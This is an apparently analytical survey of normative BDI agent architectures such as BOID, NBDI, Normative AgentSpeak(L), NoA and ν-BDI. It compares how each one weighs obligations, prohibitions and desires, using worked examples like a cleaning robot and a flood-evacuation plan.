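- Intention: true → conference
- Desire: true → luxury
- Obligation: conference → ¬luxury

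Assume that it has no relevant observations or beliefs, so the extension starts out empty.

Under BIOD, the agent first applies the intention and adds the conference. The condition of the obligation now holds, so the agent adds ¬luxury. This blocks the desire, and the agent plans a trip with a modest hotel.

Under the selfish order BIDO, the agent again adds the conference first, but then it applies the desire, which adds the luxury hotel. The obligation's condition holds, but its conclusion contradicts the extension, so the agent cannot apply the obligation.

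Under BODI, the agent does not comply with its obligation, even though obligations come directly after beliefs. When it first checks the obligation rule, the extension does not yet contain the conference, so the rule does not apply. The agent moves on to its desires and adds the luxury hotel, then reaches the intention and adds the conference. The feedback loop takes it back to the obligation, whose condition is now true, but the luxury hotel is already in the extension and blocks the obligation.

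| Order | Type | Goals, in the order the agent adds them | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | social, stable | conference, ¬luxury | yes |
| BOID | social | conference, ¬luxury | yes |
| BODI | social, open-minded | luxury, conference | no |
| BIDO | selfish, stable | conference, luxury | no |
| BDIO | selfish | luxury, conference | no |
| BDOI | selfish, open-minded | luxury, conference | no |

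"Social" therefore means only that an obligation takes priority over a desire when both rules apply at the same moment. If the BODI agent had already arrived at the conference, its observations would include this fact, so the obligation would come first and the agent would give up the luxury hotel, though it might already have paid for a night there.

A designer could remove the timing problem by making the obligation unconditional, as true → ¬(conference ∧ luxury). A BODI agent would then adopt this restriction first and the luxury hotel second. Together these imply that the agent does not go to the conference, so it would comply by dropping the trip and keeping the hotel. Broersen and colleagues' prototype could not run this version, because it does not accept conclusions that contain an "or", and "not both" is equivalent to "not the one or not the other".

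Broersen and colleagues work through a larger version of the case, in which a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent is obliged not to spend too much, so it now needs a cheap hotel. A BIOD agent adds the flight, the conference and the obligation to save money. The feedback loop then leads it to believe that it needs a cheap hotel, which blocks its desire for a better one. For a BIDO agent, they report an extension with the flight, the conference and the better hotel. By their own definition, though, the agent should still add the goal of not spending too much, because nothing in the extension contradicts it. It would then have a budget that its other choices have made impossible to keep. To detect this conflict, it would need a further belief rule saying that an expensive flight and a better hotel together cost too much. As Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) explain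 in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, BOID does not apply rules in reverse, so the agent detects a conflict only if the designer has written a rule that runs in the right direction.

The 2005 article also compares BOID with deontic action programs, an earlier approach in which an obligation to do something always leads the agent to do it. Broersen and colleagues object that such a program does not allow the agent to violate an obligation.

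### Why the agent builds whole extensions before choosing

So far ρ has given each rule a different number, so the agent has built a single extension. If two rules share a number, the agent builds a separate extension for each choice. Dastani and van der Torre give the example of an agent that intends to smoke, intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas, and believes that it is in one. If the two intentions have equal priority, the agent smokes in one extension but not in the other. In this version of BOID, an added component ranks the extensions and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner finds no feasible plan for it, the component sends the next best.

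Settling each conflict as soon as it comes up can go wrong, although it would take less work. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, Al is obliged to do one task for his boss, Bob, and another for a co-worker, Chris, but he cannot do both. A further norm requires Al to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task.

Suppose that Al faces a penalty of 1 for neglecting Bob's task, 2 for neglecting Chris's, and 5 for leaving Bob uninformed, and that he cannot reach Bob today. If Al compares only the two conflicting obligations, he helps Chris and accepts a penalty of 1. The duty to tell Bob then becomes active, Al cannot fulfil it, and the total rises to 6. If he had helped Bob, the total would have been 2. The duty to inform should have decided Al's choice, even though it arose only after he had chosen.

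Dignum and colleagues solve this within a single cycle of the BDI interpreter. Before the agent deliberates, the interpreter adds "potential deontic events" for the norms that would become active under some of the agent's options. Without the duty to inform, Al has three options: Bob's task, Chris's task or neither. With a duty to inform both colleagues, he has eight options, because each one also specifies whom he tells. A socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris. But suppose Chris is under severe personal stress, and the organisation has a norm of meeting obligations to people under such stress. There is no objective ranking of the two considerations, so Al may instead do Chris's task and tell Bob.

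BOID reaches a similar result by working out the full consequences of each choice. One extension contains Bob's task, and the other contains Chris's task, the neglect of Bob's task and the duty to tell Bob. The match is not exact because the original norm concerns what Al intends, whereas BOID's rules in their basic form concern only what happens. The 2005 article notes this limit and suggests a richer language for the rules.

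Once the extensions are built, the agent still has to choose one. Broersen and colleagues list several strategies, such as choosing at random, choosing the extension with the most desires, or choosing the one that overlaps most with the others, and say that all of them have drawbacks. None would reliably lead Al to the right decision, because none takes into account how much it matters that Bob remains uninformed. They also mention attaching gains and losses to the rules, which would let Al make the comparison above, but leave this to further research.

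### Are fixed priorities too rigid?

In BOID's control loop, the designer sets ρ once, before the first observation. Dignum and colleagues criticise agents with a fixed social attitude because they cannot become less altruistic after someone has cheated them, or treat partners differently. They also want an agent to take the same norm more or less seriously depending on the circumstances, so that a norm against deleting files carries little weight when a file contains a virus. They direct this criticism at agents that maximise a fixed utility function, but it also applies to a fixed ranking of components. A social BOID agent would keep the infected file unless the norm included an exception or removing viruses was itself a higher-priority obligation.

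Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires and other obligations below them. They handle this by dividing BOID's components. The cleaning robot's obligations could form two groups, one for safety and one for house rules, with its desires ranked between them. The 2005 article adds that the components may be coordinated dynamically, which would allow the order to change while the agent is running.

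Dastani and van der Torre recommend agent types for applications where the designer cannot specify behaviour for each situation in advance. "Obligations before desires" is useful there because it covers cases nobody has thought of. Dividing the rules into more groups reduces this advantage, because the designer has to foresee more comparisons. With only one rule in each group, the designer is ranking individual rules again.

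Even a fine-grained priority order cannot add reasons together. If a desire has priority over three obligations that conflict with it, the agent applies the desire first and violates all three, however serious the combined violation is. An agent must assign quantities to its reasons if it should respond to their number and strength.

### NBDI: norms that raise and lower the priority of desires

Neto, da Silva and de Lucena propose such an agent in *NBDI*. They have it generate its desires without regard to norms because they want it to remain autonomous. For each active norm, the agent then works out how much fulfilling it and violating it would each contribute to its desires, counting rewards and punishments. It decides to fulfil the norm if doing so scores at least as high as violating it.

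Their example is a rescue unit that wants to evacuate aid workers from a dangerous place in bad weather. Three norms are active, and each element of a norm counts for 1:

| Norm | Score if fulfilled | Score if violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obligation to evacuate the workers | +3 | −1 |
| 2. Prohibition on evacuating in bad weather | −1 | −2 |
| 3. Prohibition on using helicopters in bad weather | +1 | −1 |

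Norm 1 scores +3 because the unit already wants to evacuate the workers and would receive two rewards, more troops and more helicopters. Each of the three norms is worth fulfilling on its own, but norms 1 and 2 conflict over the same action, so the agent compares its two options. Fulfilling norm 1 and violating norm 2 gives 3 − 2 = 1, while fulfilling norm 2 and violating norm 1 gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent evacuates the workers.

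These scores do not quite follow from Neto and colleagues' algorithm. The punishments in the example are obligations to hand back troops or helicopters, and the algorithm scores such a punishment as zero unless the agent wants what the punishment requires. Violating any of the norms would then score 0. The agent would decide at once to violate norm 2, since fulfilling it scores −1, and no conflict with norm 1 would arise. The final decision is the same with either set of scores.

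Next, the agent adjusts the priorities of its desires. An obligation that it has decided to fulfil adds 1 to the priority of a matching desire, a prohibition subtracts 1, and the desire with the highest priority becomes an intention. A change of 1 can be too small to affect the choice. If the robot's desire to vacuum has priority 5 and its next desire has priority 3, a prohibition on vacuuming lowers the first to 4, and the robot still vacuums even though it decided to fulfil the norm. Neto and colleagues say that the change should depend on the importance of the norm, but their algorithm always uses 1.

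The algorithm also cannot create a goal from an obligation. If the house rules oblige the robot to water the plants and it has no desire to do so, it can accept the norm but has no corresponding desire whose priority it could raise. In BOID, an obligation rule adds its conclusion to the extension whether or not the agent wants it. Neto and colleagues say that BOID's ordering could replace their own step for selecting desires, and that might be an improvement for obligations the agent has no desire to fulfil.

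In 2004, before NBDI, López y López and Márquez proposed an architecture in which, according to Neto and colleagues, agents evaluate the positive and negative effects of norms on their desires and then decide whether to comply. Neto and colleagues criticise this evaluation for leaving out rewards. In the rescue example, leaving them out would lower the value of complying with norm 1, the ban on helicopters, from +3 to +1, which is no more than the value of violating it. The value of complying with norm 3 would fall from +1 to −1, but the unit would still evacuate the workers because violating that norm is worth −2.

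Agents of this kind comply with norms only as far as doing so serves their desires. The prohibition on flying people out in bad weather presumably protects the passengers, but the agents don't consider this purpose when deciding whether to comply. If the commander doubled the reward for the evacuation, the unit would have a stronger reason to ignore the prohibition, even though the weather would be just as dangerous.

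### Three preference orderings

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, treat the interests of others as a source of motivation separate from the agent's own desires. For them, a norm belongs to a society or organisation, while an obligation is something one agent owes another, usually with a penalty attached. Desires rank the possible states of the world by what the agent wants, norms by social benefit, and obligations by the punishment that a violation would bring.

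They illustrate this with a software agent that has to buy a book and accidentally commits to buying it three times. It has ordered a copy from Amazon for $40, won an eBay auction at $35, and promised to buy through a broker called El Cheapo, which has found a copy for $28. Its budget is $50, and it needs only one copy. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, withdrawing from eBay damages its public reputation, and breaking the promise to El Cheapo causes some inconvenience.

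Including the cancellation fee, the copy from El Cheapo costs $38, the one from Amazon $40 and the one from eBay $45. The agent's desire to spend little favours El Cheapo. Its obligations favour Amazon, because a breach there brings the most definite penalty. The norms favour eBay, because they give public commitments priority over others.

Norms in this model can refer directly to goals. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg write the norm of keeping one's commitments as N(G(φ) | O(φ)), which means that if the agent is obliged to bring about φ, it is a norm that it should have φ as a goal. An obligation still does not automatically become a goal, because this norm competes with the agent's desires and with the same norm applied to its other commitments.

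A separate process weighs the three orderings and produces goals. Goals, unlike desires, must be consistent and achievable, so the process may reject a new goal or abandon an old one. It also drops goals that no longer have a reason behind them, such as earning money after a lottery win. A second process then turns goals into intentions.

This model is more flexible than a fixed ranking because the weighing can depend on the situation. If the agent expects no further dealings with eBay or El Cheapo, the obligation to Amazon may prevail. If Amazon waives its fee and the agent uses eBay regularly, it may pay eBay instead. However, when each of the three orderings puts a different seller first, the agent still has to decide how much each ordering counts, which BOID settles with ρ. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg call the general problem complex and difficult, and offer solutions only for some simple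 cases.

### Violations that arise from the means

Filtering goals works well when the goal itself is objectionable, as with the luxury hotel, but less well when only some ways of reaching the goal violate a norm. Suppose the cleaning robot is a BIOD agent and there is cereal on the floor at eleven at night. The obligation rule "after ten → ¬noise" adds quiet to the extension, and the robot's desire then adds a clean floor. Nothing contradicts either goal, because a robot with a brush can achieve both.

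Whether the robot complies depends on the planner. If the planner treats quiet as a condition that every step must satisfy, it will choose the brush. If it treats quiet as another state to reach, it may have the robot run the vacuum cleaner for an hour and then switch it off. Broersen and colleagues specify only that the planner turns the extension into actions, so the architecture allows both.

Adding the belief rule "clean floor → noise" to the choice of goals would not solve this. By the time the robot adopts the goal of a clean floor, the extension already contains ¬noise, which blocks the prediction. The 2005 article makes this kind of blocking a requirement of realism. If an agent believes p, desires q, and believes that q would make p false, it may keep p and adopt q, but it may not let q overturn p. This prevents wishful thinking, but it can also prevent the agent from recognising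 the side effects of its goals. A robot that assumes by default that the neighbours are asleep would go on assuming it while vacuuming.

The reverse rule, "¬noise → ¬clean floor", does have an effect, but it is too strong. The robot gives up cleaning until morning, even though it could use the brush. A list of fallbacks would soften this. *The rationale behind the concept of goal* proposes representing an agent's preferences as sequences of acceptable outcomes, which its beliefs and norms then filter. The robot could prefer a vacuumed floor tonight, then a swept floor tonight, then a vacuumed floor tomorrow, and the quiet rule would remove only the first of these. This works because the list already mentions the means of cleaning. For a longer task, the designer would have to list a separate outcome for every way of doing it.

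The rescue unit has the same difficulty. It is obliged to evacuate the workers but prohibited from using helicopters to do so. The goal is the same whether the unit flies or drives, so no decision about that goal can ensure that the unit respects the prohibition. NBDI therefore adds a step in which the prohibition lowers the priority of every plan that uses a helicopter.

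## Removing, adding and labelling plans

A norm about means, such as the rescue unit's helicopter ban, can act on a BDI agent's plan library before the agent chooses a plan. The agent can remove plans that would violate the norm, add plans that fulfil it, or keep every plan and label those that would violate it.

### Normative AgentSpeak(L)

AgentSpeak(L) is a programming language for BDI agents in which the programmer writes the plan library in advance. In 2009, Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck proposed an extension, Normative AgentSpeak(L), that lets the agent change its library while it is running. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, describe it as adding goals to deal with obligations and suppressing plans to deal with prohibitions. The details depend on whether the norm concerns an action or a state:

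- Obligation to perform an action: the agent creates a plan that responds to the norm's activation by performing the action.
- Obligation to bring about a state: the agent creates a plan that responds to the norm's activation by adopting the state as a goal.
- Prohibition on an action: the agent suppresses every plan whose body contains the action.
- Prohibition on a state: the agent suppresses every plan whose body would bring about the state.

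In Dignum and colleagues' architecture, an obligation could arrive as an event for which the agent had no plan. Creating a plan solves this problem for obligatory actions but only partly solves it for obligatory states, because the agent still needs another plan that achieves the goal, or a planner that can build one.

Prohibitions on states are the hardest of the four cases because the agent has to know what its actions cause, whereas it can find a forbidden action by reading its plan bodies. Winikoff and colleagues point out that BDI platforms do not provide this look-ahead. They suggest prohibiting the action that leads to the forbidden state instead, so that "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board the train without a ticket". They concede that the two are not equivalent, though the substitution often works. It fails, for example, if a passenger boards with a ticket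 and then throws it away.

### A plan library before and after ten o'clock

Suppose the cleaning robot has four plans. The house rules prohibit the state of noise from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and oblige the robot to lock the front door at 10 p.m. In the table, each plan's trigger comes before the colon and its context condition comes after it.

| Plan | Trigger : context | Body | Before ten | After ten |
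|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | +spill(X) : dry(X) | go(X), vacuum(X) | available | suppressed |
| Sweep | +spill(X) : dry(X) | go(X), sweep(X) | available | available |
| Mop | +spill(X) : wet(X) | go(X), mop(X) | available | available |
| Empty bin | +bin_full : true | lift_bin, tip_down_chute | available | suppressed |
| Lock up | +ten_oclock : true | lock(front_door) | absent | created |

When someone spills cereal at eleven, the triggers for both sweeping and mopping match. The cereal is dry, which rules out mopping, so the robot uses the brush. It doesn't have to reason about noise again, because it did so when it changed the library. If the bin fills up at midnight, the robot has no plan for emptying it, and the rubbish stays there until morning. A rule that prohibited only the action of vacuuming would have left the bin plan in place, and the robot would have woken the neighbours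 by tipping bottles down the chute.

When a norm expires, the agent restores the plans it suppressed and deletes the ones it created. It therefore has to store suppressed plans and record which norm suppressed which plan. Suppose a second rule prohibits vacuuming until nine because a baby is asleep. If the robot restored all its plans at seven, when the first rule expires, it would violate the second. It should restore the bin plan at seven and the vacuuming plan at nine.

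Changing the library also does not affect plan instances that are already among the agent's intentions. A robot that starts vacuuming at five to ten already has an instance of the vacuuming plan among its intentions, so it must check its intentions as well as the library when the quiet rule becomes active.

Plans that call other plans cause a further problem. Suppose a plan for preparing a flat for new tenants includes the step "clean the floor" and leaves the choice of method until later. Its own body contains no noisy action, so it stays in the library. This works as long as the robot can sweep. If vacuuming were the only way to clean a floor, the robot would start preparing the flat and get stuck halfway.

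Winikoff and colleagues object that an agent of this kind cannot intentionally violate a norm. Once it has suppressed the noisy plans, it no longer considers them, even in an emergency. It can decide to disobey only when it accepts or rejects the norm. The effect is close to regimentation, although the agent can still violate a prohibition if it is mistaken about what its plans cause.

They also count the 2009 design among those that cannot add steps to an existing plan. This matters for an obligation such as having a ticket when travelling by train. The agent can add buying a ticket as a separate goal, but it pursues that goal alongside its travel plan, which doesn't make it wait for the ticket before boarding.

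### NoA: testing each option against the norms

In *NoA*, Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) present an architecture for agents motivated by norms. Obligations motivate a NoA agent to achieve a state or perform an action, prohibitions restrict what it does, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities.

Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, illustrate the language with a world of toy blocks. A belief or a goal is a statement about the blocks, such as on("a","c"), which means that block a is on block c. A plan such as shift("a","b","c") moves block a from b to c. Each plan also declares its effects, which for this one would be that a is on c and b is clear, and that a is no longer on b and c is no longer clear. A norm names the role it applies to and an activity, which is either achieving a state or performing an action:

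- obligation(r, achieve on("a","c"))
- prohibition(r, perform shift("a","b","c"))

For example, one norm may require anyone in role r to get block a onto block c, while another forbids them from moving it there from b. If the agent's only plan is to move a from b to c, the two norms conflict. Kollingbaum and colleagues call this an indirect conflict, because one norm concerns an action and the other a state that the action brings about. An agent that compared only the wording of the norms would not detect the conflict.

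The declared effects supply the look-ahead that Winikoff and colleagues find missing from BDI platforms, at least for one plan at a time. A candidate plan p is consistent with the agent's norms if it passes three checks:

1. p ∉ T<sub>F</sub>: the plan is not a forbidden action.
2. S<sub>F</sub> ∩ effects(p) = ∅: none of its effects is a forbidden state.
3. S<sub>O</sub> ∩ neg_effects(p) = ∅: it does not undo any state that the agent is obliged to achieve.

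The plan shift("a","b","c") would fail the first check because of the prohibition above. It would fail the second if a norm forbade leaving block b clear, and the third if the agent were also obliged to clear block c.

The third check covers only obligatory states, so a plan can still pass if it prevents the agent from performing an action it is obliged to perform later. The test also relies on the programmer to declare every relevant effect. If the programmer of the cleaning robot listed "clean floor" as an effect of vacuuming but forgot noise, vacuuming at midnight would pass all three checks.

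#### Three levels of consistency

An agent can usually fulfil an obligation in several ways. Kollingbaum and colleagues call an obligation strongly consistent if all of these options pass the test, weakly consistent if at least one does, and inconsistent if none does.

Suppose the first variable in shift(X, Y, Z) can be a or b, the second r or s, and the third u or v, which gives eight possible actions. A prohibition on shift("a", Y, Z) covers the four that move block a. An obligation to perform shift("a", "r", Z) leaves the agent two options, and both are among the four forbidden actions, so the obligation is inconsistent. Changing the norms can solve this in several ways:

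- Narrowing the prohibition to shift("a", "s", Z) frees both options and makes the obligation strongly consistent.
- Widening the obligation to shift(X, Y, Z) gives the agent eight options, of which the four that move block b are allowed, so the obligation becomes weakly consistent.
- Adding a permission for shift("a", "r", "u") overrides the prohibition for one of the two options, which also gives weak consistency. A permission for both would give strong consistency.

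In a more realistic case, a research institute has a contract to analyse a company's data. The contract forbids it to disclose the data or exceed its budget. The institute can use a free online service, which requires users to publish their data, or a commercial one, which costs more than the budget allows. If disclosure and overspending count as effects of the two options, the test gives these results:

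| What the contract forbids | Free service | Commercial service | Obligation to deliver the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| disclosure and overspending | fails | fails | inconsistent |
| disclosure only | fails | passes | weakly consistent |
| overspending only | passes | fails | weakly consistent |
| neither | passes | passes | strongly consistent |

The institute therefore only has to persuade the company to change one of its two conditions. Weak consistency is enough for an agent to comply, but the agent has no alternative if the one permitted service is unavailable.

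The levels are most useful before an agent commits itself. Kollingbaum and Norman regard consistency with an agent's existing norms as critical in deciding whether it should adopt new ones. If the institute ran the test before signing a contract with either service, it could renegotiate while it was still free to refuse. Conflicts could still arise later, since Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee avoiding them, even in simple scenarios. They also argue that if agents can deal with conflicts as they arise, designers do not have to anticipate every exceptional situation.

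### Does NoA exclude forbidden actions?

Later accounts of NoA disagree about whether it removes forbidden actions from consideration or only labels them. Kollingbaum and colleagues write that agents in the extended version keep options that are inconsistent with their norms. The agent receives information about which options are inconsistent and then deliberates. Kollingbaum and colleagues call this "informed deliberation".

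It is less clear whether the first version of NoA deleted options or marked them and usually avoided them. Kollingbaum and Norman's 2003 summary fits both readings, since it describes prohibitions as restricting behaviour and permissions as allowing it. It is therefore wrong to describe NoA in general as a filter, though the original design may have been one.

In the extended version, each option's label links it to the norms it would violate. In the research case, the free service's label would refer to the ban on disclosure, and the commercial service's label to the spending limit. If one option violates no norms, an agent that always obeys will choose it whether the agent filters or labels. But if every option violates a norm, filtering would leave the institute's agent with no options, whereas labelling would let it compare the two violations and see which part of the contract to renegotiate.

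Labels also allow an agent to violate a norm when it could comply. Kollingbaum and colleagues call an agent norm-autonomous if it can decide whether to honour its norms or act against them. A label identifies the norm but not how serious the violation would be, so the agent needs some other way to compare a breach of confidentiality with an overspent budget. NoA does include strategies for resolving conflicts between norms, such as renegotiation.

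There is little evidence that either architecture works well in practice. Kollingbaum and Norman applied NoA agents to automated business transactions, where trust depends on the correct execution of contracts, but their summary gives no success rates or running times. The research contract is a worked example, not an experiment. Meneguzzi and Luck support Normative AgentSpeak(L) with a working implementation rather than a measured comparison. It remains unclear how long the checks take with a large plan library, or how often mistakes about effects lead to violations.

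### Adding a plan for violating the norm

Winikoff and colleagues want agents that can add steps to a plan in order to comply, knowingly violate a norm, or switch to a different plan because of it. Their method turns each norm into a goal with up to three plans, which the programmer adds to the library. For the obligation to have a valid ticket on public transport, the plans are:

- Violate: do nothing. The consequences are the cost of a possible fine and a loss of reputation.
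- Comply: buy a ticket. The consequences are the price of the ticket and a contribution to the public good.
- Not applicable: do nothing, because the agent is not a paying passenger.

The programmer then links the travel plan to this goal at a point where the agent can still comply. The link can go at the start of the plan if the operator sells tickets online, but it must come after the step of going to the station if tickets are sold only there. An agent that decides to comply therefore buys its ticket before boarding. Adding the obligation as a separate goal could not ensure this order.

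To prohibit an action, the programmer replaces every occurrence of it with a link to the norm's goal. If a norm bans phone calls on trains, for example, the programmer moves the step of making a call into the "violate" plan. The agent can then make the call on a train only by choosing to violate the norm.

The notes on consequences, which Winikoff and colleagues call valuings, are similar to NoA's labels but contain more of what the agent needs for its decision. Valuings can be as rough as "fast" or "high cost", and the agent compares them using its own preferences, without combining them into a single number. They can affect the choice between travelling by train, driving and walking.

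The method works with unmodified BDI languages, including Jason, whereas Normative AgentSpeak(L) needs an interpreter that lets an agent inspect and change its own plans. But the method requires more advance work from the programmer. Placing the links takes knowledge of the domain, such as where the operator sells tickets, and Winikoff and colleagues assume that someone gives the agent its norms explicitly. A robot that discovered a new house rule on its own would have no links for it, but with Normative AgentSpeak(L) it could suppress the noisy plans that evening.

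### When striking out a whole plan is acceptable

In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) object that architectures which guide an agent's choice of plans can limit its autonomy more than the norms require. Removing a plan also rules out its harmless uses. Meneguzzi and his co-author Luck had themselves designed one such architecture, Normative AgentSpeak(L).

In the flood plan from the first section, two of the three instances evacuate people to area 4, and the third evacuates them to area 5. If a new norm forbids evacuating anyone into area 4, an agent that suppresses the whole plan also loses the third instance, which complies. The plan was also the agent's way of sending emergency services to area 2, so suppressing it may make the agent violate its obligation to send them.

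This objection applies much less to NoA. Its test can distinguish shift("a", "r", "u") from shift("b", "r", "u"), and a failed test does not remove the option. Meneguzzi and colleagues avoid the problem in ν-BDI by placing restrictions on plan instances.

Suppressing a plan does no harm when every use of it would violate the norm. If the robot works only in occupied flats and its vacuum cleaner is always loud, suppressing the vacuuming plan at night prevents nothing that the quiet rule allows. The loss is small when the agent has a good substitute, such as the brush, or when the norm will soon expire. Suppression also takes little computation, since the agent checks its plan library only when a norm becomes active or expires and otherwise chooses plans as usual.

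Suppressing a plan can be better than judging each use separately when the agent cannot reliably tell harmless uses from harmful ones. Suppose people can hear vacuuming in some cellars but not in others, and the robot often misjudges which. If it judged each case separately, it would sometimes wake people, whereas suppressing the plan only delays some cleaning. Suppression is harder to justify when the plan is the only way to prevent serious harm, as in the flood.

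A designer can also make suppression more selective by writing narrower plans. With one plan for vacuuming flats and another for vacuuming a soundproof workshop, the robot could suppress the first and keep the second. But the designer has to guess which distinctions will matter for future norms, and each one adds more plans to the library. The flood plan, for example, would need a separate version for every area to which the agent might evacuate people.

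## Choosing and scheduling plans by their compliance

ν-BDI avoids this multiplication of plans. The library keeps a single flood plan, and a norm only limits the values that the agent can put in place of the plan's variables. Meneguzzi and colleagues set out the full version in 2015. Their agent imagines carrying out each plan instance, counts the norms it would fulfil and violate, and uses the counts to choose between instances.

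### Norms with constraints

Like Criado and colleagues' n-BDI, ν-BDI keeps abstract norms separate from their instances. It writes an abstract norm as ⟨ν, Act, Exp, id⟩, where ν is the obligation or prohibition, Act and Exp are its activation and expiry conditions, and id is a label. The formula ν can also contain a constraint, which is an equation or inequality that limits the norm to certain values of its variables. In this notation, the two norms of the flood case are:

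- Evacuation ban: F evacuate(X, Y), active when area Y is unsafe, until Y is safe.
- Deployment duty: O deploy(Z, X) with X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3, active when area X is high-risk and clear of people, until X is secured.

The constraint in the deployment duty requires emergency services to come from one of the next three areas. Without it, the designer would have to write a separate norm for every pair of areas or one norm that covered them all.

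The agent deletes an instance once its beliefs imply Exp, and the norm does not take effect if Act and Exp hold at the same time. For example, the 2012 version of ν-BDI includes a duty to fly a helicopter over any high-risk area. This duty expires when the weather there is poor, so an agent that discovers a high-risk area during a storm has no duty to fly over it.

An agent fulfils an obligation by choosing any one value that satisfies the norm's constraint, whereas a prohibition rules out every such value. Suppose an agent must send services from an area between 2 and 4, and another norm forbids sending them from areas 3 to 5. Under Meneguzzi and colleagues' definition, these norms conflict because their ranges overlap, yet the agent could comply with both by sending services from area 2.

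Norms can concern actions or states, and the choice can change what the norm means. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example of opiates. A person who takes heroin breaks the law, but a patient who takes prescribed morphine does not. A ban on being under the influence of an opiate would wrongly include the patient.

### The flood case, step by step

In the 2015 version of the case, area 1 is high-risk and areas 2 to 5 are not. John and Mary are in area 1, and Lee, an emergency worker, is in area 3. When the water in area 1 reaches a medium level, the agent fills in the flood plan. The plan's context condition requires Y < Z, which leaves six ways to choose where people go (Y) and where the services come from (Z). The agent simulates each instance on a copy of its beliefs and updates its norms after every step. With Y = 2 and Z = 3, the simulation runs as follows:

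1. isolate(1) closes off area 1, which makes area 2 unsafe. This activates the ban on evacuating anyone into area 2.
2. evacuate(1, 2) moves John and Mary to area 2 and violates the ban. Area 1 is now clear, which activates the deployment duty.
3. deploy(3, 1) sends Lee to area 1. Area 3 is within the permitted range of 2 to 4, so the agent fulfils the duty. Area 1 is now secured and area 2 is safe again, so both norms expire.

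The plan's first step activated the ban on area 2, so an agent that checked the plan only against the norms active at the start of deliberation would have found nothing wrong with area 2.

Counting +1 for each norm fulfilled and −1 for each norm violated, Meneguzzi and colleagues obtain these scores:

| People go to | Services come from | Evacuation ban | Deployment duty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
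| area 2 | area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends services from area 4. The ban has made area 2 a poor choice for Y, but the plan itself is still available.

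These scores assume that every area has emergency staff to send. In the example's data, the only emergency worker, Lee, is in area 3, so nobody arrives if the agent sends services from area 4. The agent has still performed deploy(4, 1), which is all the duty requires, and by the published definitions this instance would still rank highest, with a score of 1. A duty to have emergency staff present in area 1 would avoid the problem, because it would concern the state rather than the action.

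The only instance that sends Lee also moves people into the unsafe area. A better solution would be to evacuate people to area 4 and send Lee from area 3, which complies with both norms. The agent never considers it, because a compliance check can rank only the instances that the plan allows, and the condition Y < Z rules this one out. The programmer needed that condition only to keep the two areas distinct, and Y ≠ Z would have done so without excluding half the combinations.

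### From annotating plans to simulating them

In the 2012 version, Meneguzzi and colleagues used annotations instead of simulation. The agent goes through its plan library and attaches to each step the constraints of any active norm that applies to it. In their example, the final step of the flood plan is to reroute traffic. If areas 3 and 6 are unsafe and traffic around area 2 must pass through areas 3 to 5, the annotated plan is:

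- isolate(2)
- evacuate(2, Y), with Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6
- reroute(2, Z), with 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5

When the agent creates a plan instance, it checks whether the chosen values satisfy all these constraints, so it can reject a non-compliant instance before executing any of it. The number of checks is at most the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan and the number of active norms. For 100 plans of up to five steps and 20 norms, the maximum is 10,000 checks.

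Annotation uses only the norms that are active when the agent annotates its plans, so it would miss the ban that isolate(1) activates. The published algorithm also seems to mishandle prohibitions on a range. It turns a prohibition into a constraint on the plan by negating each part of the norm's constraint separately. A ban on evacuating people to areas 3 to 5 therefore becomes Y < 3 and Y > 5, instead of Y < 3 or Y > 5. No area satisfies both conditions, so the agent would reject every destination, including the safe ones.

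Simulation avoids both problems but takes more work, because the agent has to examine each instance instead of each plan. The six instances in the flood case have three steps each, or 18 in total. With 20 low-risk areas, there would be 190 instances and 570 steps. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest simulating identical steps only once. In the flood case, all six instances begin with isolate(1), and there are only three different evacuations, so 10 simulated steps would be enough.

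They say that their algorithms need very little computation and that tests on the emergency scenario support this. However, they report no running times and leave a detailed complexity analysis to future work. The claim is plausible for short plans with few variables, but the number of instances can grow quickly when a plan has several variables with many possible values.

Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial beliefs contain no unfilled variables, its actions never introduce any, so each simulated step leads to a definite set of beliefs. They also prove that a fulfilled obligation stays fulfilled and a violated prohibition stays violated whatever the agent does next, so the agent can record the result and stop checking that norm. The proof about obligations applies only to duties to achieve something once. A duty to keep a road open until morning would need a check at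 every step, and the 2015 version leaves such duties out.

### Utility and the acceptance of violations

ν-BDI combines compliance with the value of the plan's goal in one formula:

utility = base utility + f × f<sub>w</sub> − v × v<sub>w</sub>

Here f is the number of norms the instance fulfils, v is the number it violates, and f<sub>w</sub> and v<sub>w</sub> are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation. The flood table uses a base utility of 0 and weights of 1. An agent with other settings may violate a norm even when it could comply. Suppose a violation has a weight of 4 and a fulfilment has a weight of 1. One instance achieves a goal worth 10 but violates one norm, while another achieves a goal worth 3, fulfils one norm and violates none. The agent chooses the first instance, since its utility is 10 − 4 = 6 and the second's is 3 + 1 = 4.

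The designer can make the agent stricter by setting the base utilities and f<sub>w</sub> to 0. Any violation then makes an instance's utility negative, so the agent can discard the instance without simulating its remaining steps. Such an agent does nothing if every instance violates a norm. As a compromise, Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest limiting the number of violations per instance. The agent could start with a limit of zero and raise it one at a time until at least one instance qualifies, so that it accepts no more violations than the goal requires.

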